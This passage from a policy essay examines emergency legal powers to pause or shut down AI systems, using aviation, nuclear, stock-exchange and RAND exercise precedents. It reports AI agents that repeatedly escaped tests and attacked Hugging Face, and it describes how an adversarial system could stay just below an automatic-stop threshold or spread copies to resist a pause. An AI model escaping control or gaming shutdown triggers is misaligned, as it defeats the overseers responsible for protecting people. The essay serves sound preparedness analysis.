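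But the nurses' routine takes seconds, and somebody wrote it long before the patient arrived. Posner and Vermeule's argument applies most strongly to a different sort of check, such as asking a judge to assess an unfamiliar threat at midnight. Holmes himself accepted that following rules slavishly can hinder a response.

OpenAI's experience supports Holmes on the short checks. In June its staff had full discretion and used it to keep a dangerous test running. The company has since adopted a fixed rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule reduces their discretion and should help them act faster.

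The incident also weakens the claim that the executive knows best. In July two private companies had the useful facts, and the government had to learn them from the companies' announcements. Posner and Vermeule could reply that Congress and the courts knew no more than the president did. The executive's speed is still a reason to let it act first, but its knowledge is a poor reason to let it act without review afterwards.

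### Which safeguards delay the first action?

Some safeguards delay the government's first action, while others add no delay because they work alongside it or only afterwards. The delays below are rough estimates for a well-prepared country:

| Safeguard | Delay before the first action |
|---|---|
| Approval by the legislature | Days or weeks |
| Approval by a judge | Hours or days |
| A chance for the company to respond first | Hours or days |
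| Joint custody, with several keyholders | Minutes to days, depending on who is available |
| A code that armed robots need before entering a protected area | Minutes, if a keyholder answers |
| A written order with reasons | Minutes to an hour |
| Secure logs and prompt publication | None |
| Expiry dates | None |
| Renewal votes | None |
| Court review within a week | None |
| Compensation and return of property | None |

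A legislature could adopt every safeguard in the bottom half of the table and still let an official switch off a model within the hour. Ackerman's escalator has demanding voting requirements, but it would let a president act alone for the first week or two. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act without giving the developer a chance to respond if the danger is too immediate.

Safeguards that apply after a government acts may still slow it down. The prospect of a hostile judge or a large compensation bill makes officials check their evidence, but it may also make them hesitate, which Posner and Vermeule would consider a drawback.

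The safeguards that cause delay are most valuable for measures that are rarely needed within the hour. Once a pause has stopped a dangerous model from acting, the government can usually wait a day for several keyholders to approve a takeover or a copy of the weights. Separating the power to pause from the powers to take over and copy would remove most of the conflict between speed and control.

Sometimes the government can't wait. It might need a company's model to keep running because the model is finding the flaws an attacker is using. Or the company's management might be the danger, and could move the weights overnight. A temporary order freezing the weights where they are, with an outside observer in the building, would deal with some of these cases without giving the government a copy.

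### Act first, answer within days

American aviation law already works roughly this way. If the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate, an appeal normally puts the suspension on hold. But in an emergency, the agency can make the suspension take effect immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and finish the appeal within 60.

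The agency can therefore act without delay, but it has to defend its claim of urgency to an outsider within about a week. The FRONTIER Act would not give a company under a provisional order such a quick outside review.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also make a safety order effective immediately. The plant's owner can ask for a hearing and, in the meantime, argue that the order should not apply yet because it is based on suspicion or error. In March 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The closure was easy to justify, but the owner then had to show that it had changed how it ran the plant, and neither reactor ran again for about two years. An AI company could face a similarly long wait if regulators wanted proof that it had fixed its safety culture as well as its model.

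Officials who have the power to act at once may still wait. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day. The American regulator waited until 13 March, when new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause. As in the Hugging Face case, the delay came from working out what had happened, not from legal safeguards.

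### Attacks at machine speed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, or about 140 an hour if they were spread evenly over the five days from 9 to 13 July. At that rate, the agents could take around 70 more actions before OpenAI's new 30-minute rule required anyone to stop them, and a faster system could take far more. No official can approve each response in time, even if the law doesn't require a second signature.

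Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem by making trading halts automatic, so nobody has to decide when to impose one. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. It applies to everybody, and trading restarts without a vote or a court case. The rule gives the government no control over anyone's shares.

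In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes similar circuit-breakers for AI accidents, such as several systems driving each other into an unintended spiral. A circuit-breaker could automatically cut off one data centre, then restart it in a restricted mode while engineers look for the fault. If the circuit-breaker itself failed, it should leave the system disconnected. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, he prefers increasingly severe measures, each needing approval at a higher level. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

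He separates the two because an adversary adapts. A system with access to the threshold for an automatic stop could stay just below it. Even ordinary traders react to such limits. In January 2016 China began halting trading when the market fell 5 percent and again at 7 percent. On 7 January investors rushed to sell before the second limit, and the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

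An automatic stop still needs safeguards, but they have to be in place before it is triggered. A regulator can approve the trigger, publish what the stop affects and set the longest time it can last. Officials shouldn't be able to change the trigger during a crisis without outside approval, or they could use a technical rule to switch off whatever they liked.

### False alarms

Acting faster also leads to more mistakes. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent runs a day, and one run in a million is dangerous. A monitor that wrongly flags one safe run in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day. A dangerous run would occur about once every ten days, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

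The company can tolerate alarms that each pause a single run for half an hour, but if each alarm switched off a service that banks relied on, the monitor would do more harm than the agents. Requiring a second, fully independent monitor to agree would cut false alarms to about one every ten days. If both monitors caught every danger, roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, two monitors built on similar models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

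It therefore makes sense to automate small, reversible stops and leave large ones to people. Gruetzemacher largely agrees. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns of power or other critical infrastructure, except perhaps with extreme thresholds, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

### When neither choice can be undone

Reviewing a measure afterward works badly if its effects can't be undone, as with a death from a mistaken strike or a secret copy of the weights. Prior approval is worth some delay for measures that could have such effects.

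Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If an AI system is about to help somebody release a pathogen, or is shutting off water to a city, people may die because of an hour's delay. Pausing the system is usually still the right first step, because the government can reverse it. The hard cases are those where a pause doesn't work, for example because copies of the system have spread to thousands of machines.

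The most extreme step on Gruetzemacher's ladder is for governments to cut electricity and factory production across large areas, accepting a near-certain catastrophe to avoid a worse one. He would require extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political level, but concedes that nobody may reach such confidence quickly. No choice of safeguards solves this problem, so a society can only decide in advance whether it would rather risk acting needlessly or acting too late, and who would decide if its leaders couldn't be reached.

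### When the shutdown does the damage

The people defending a system may need AI as much as the attacker does. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from a hacker writing it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

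A government shutdown order could have the same effect as that refusal, but on every defender at once. A company with its own vetted model could carry on, but a small hospital probably wouldn't have one. Approved lists, like the one the Commerce Department drew up in June, can protect some defenders, but officials would have to prepare the list before the attack and check that the approved users weren't running the system they wanted to stop.

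For hospitals and banks, the closest large example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, banks had trouble serving customers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights over several days. The case shows that a short interruption can take days to put right, although the damage might be smaller if a hospital lost an AI model, because its computers would still work.

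An emergency shutdown can leave dangers that still have to be managed. When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. Their fuel still needed cooling, but the tsunami that followed knocked out power to the pumps, and three reactors melted down. Similarly, a hospital whose AI system sets drug doses needs a safe way of working once that system stops, and a power grid that relies on AI needs operators who can take over by hand.

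Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents enter essential systems, and that countries should therefore invest in resilience. Backups would also help a government act faster. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know its side effects are manageable. A minister who doesn't know how many intensive care units depend on a model will want to find out before shutting it down, which could take longer than a judge's review.

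### What the planning exercises found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. The exercises began in spring 2025. Across the exercises, 50 players, including current and former officials, acted as the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, they first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

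Their preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was to blame. If they blamed China, they favoured an assertive response that might include mobilising forces near Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they couldn't easily do both.

The players mentioned some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots. An emergency law could let the government briefly isolate such data centres before anyone had identified the attacker, but require better evidence for any action aimed at a particular country or company.

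The players also found that the government could do little to shut systems down selectively. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be, and they wanted a plan that didn't exist. The exercises didn't measure how long each decision would take, and they can't show how real officials would behave, since RAND invited the players and wrote a story in which AI was the culprit. But four different groups ran into many of the same gaps.

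*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found that companies and governments had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's decision of 27 June 2026 illustrates the problem, because the staff on call had the facts but apparently no rule requiring them to stop.

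China has put more of this into a general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that official guidelines for AI services cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They suggest that developers should respond to an emergency by suspending or restricting access to critically dangerous models and reporting to the authorities. Their own proposal concentrates on prevention. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to what they will do if they find any.

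Zhang and colleagues also compare incident-reporting deadlines elsewhere. California gives developers 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. A duty to report earlier warning signs, such as agents repeatedly escaping from a test, might have brought in outsiders in May or June.

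*Taking control* (2023) proposed regular drills in which regulators would time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Such drills would be a cheap way to find out which stage is slowest. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday, so a useful drill might begin outside working hours, with a practice order at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The company would have to verify the order, find every copy of a harmless test model and switch them off, while a hospital that had agreed to take part tried to work without the model.
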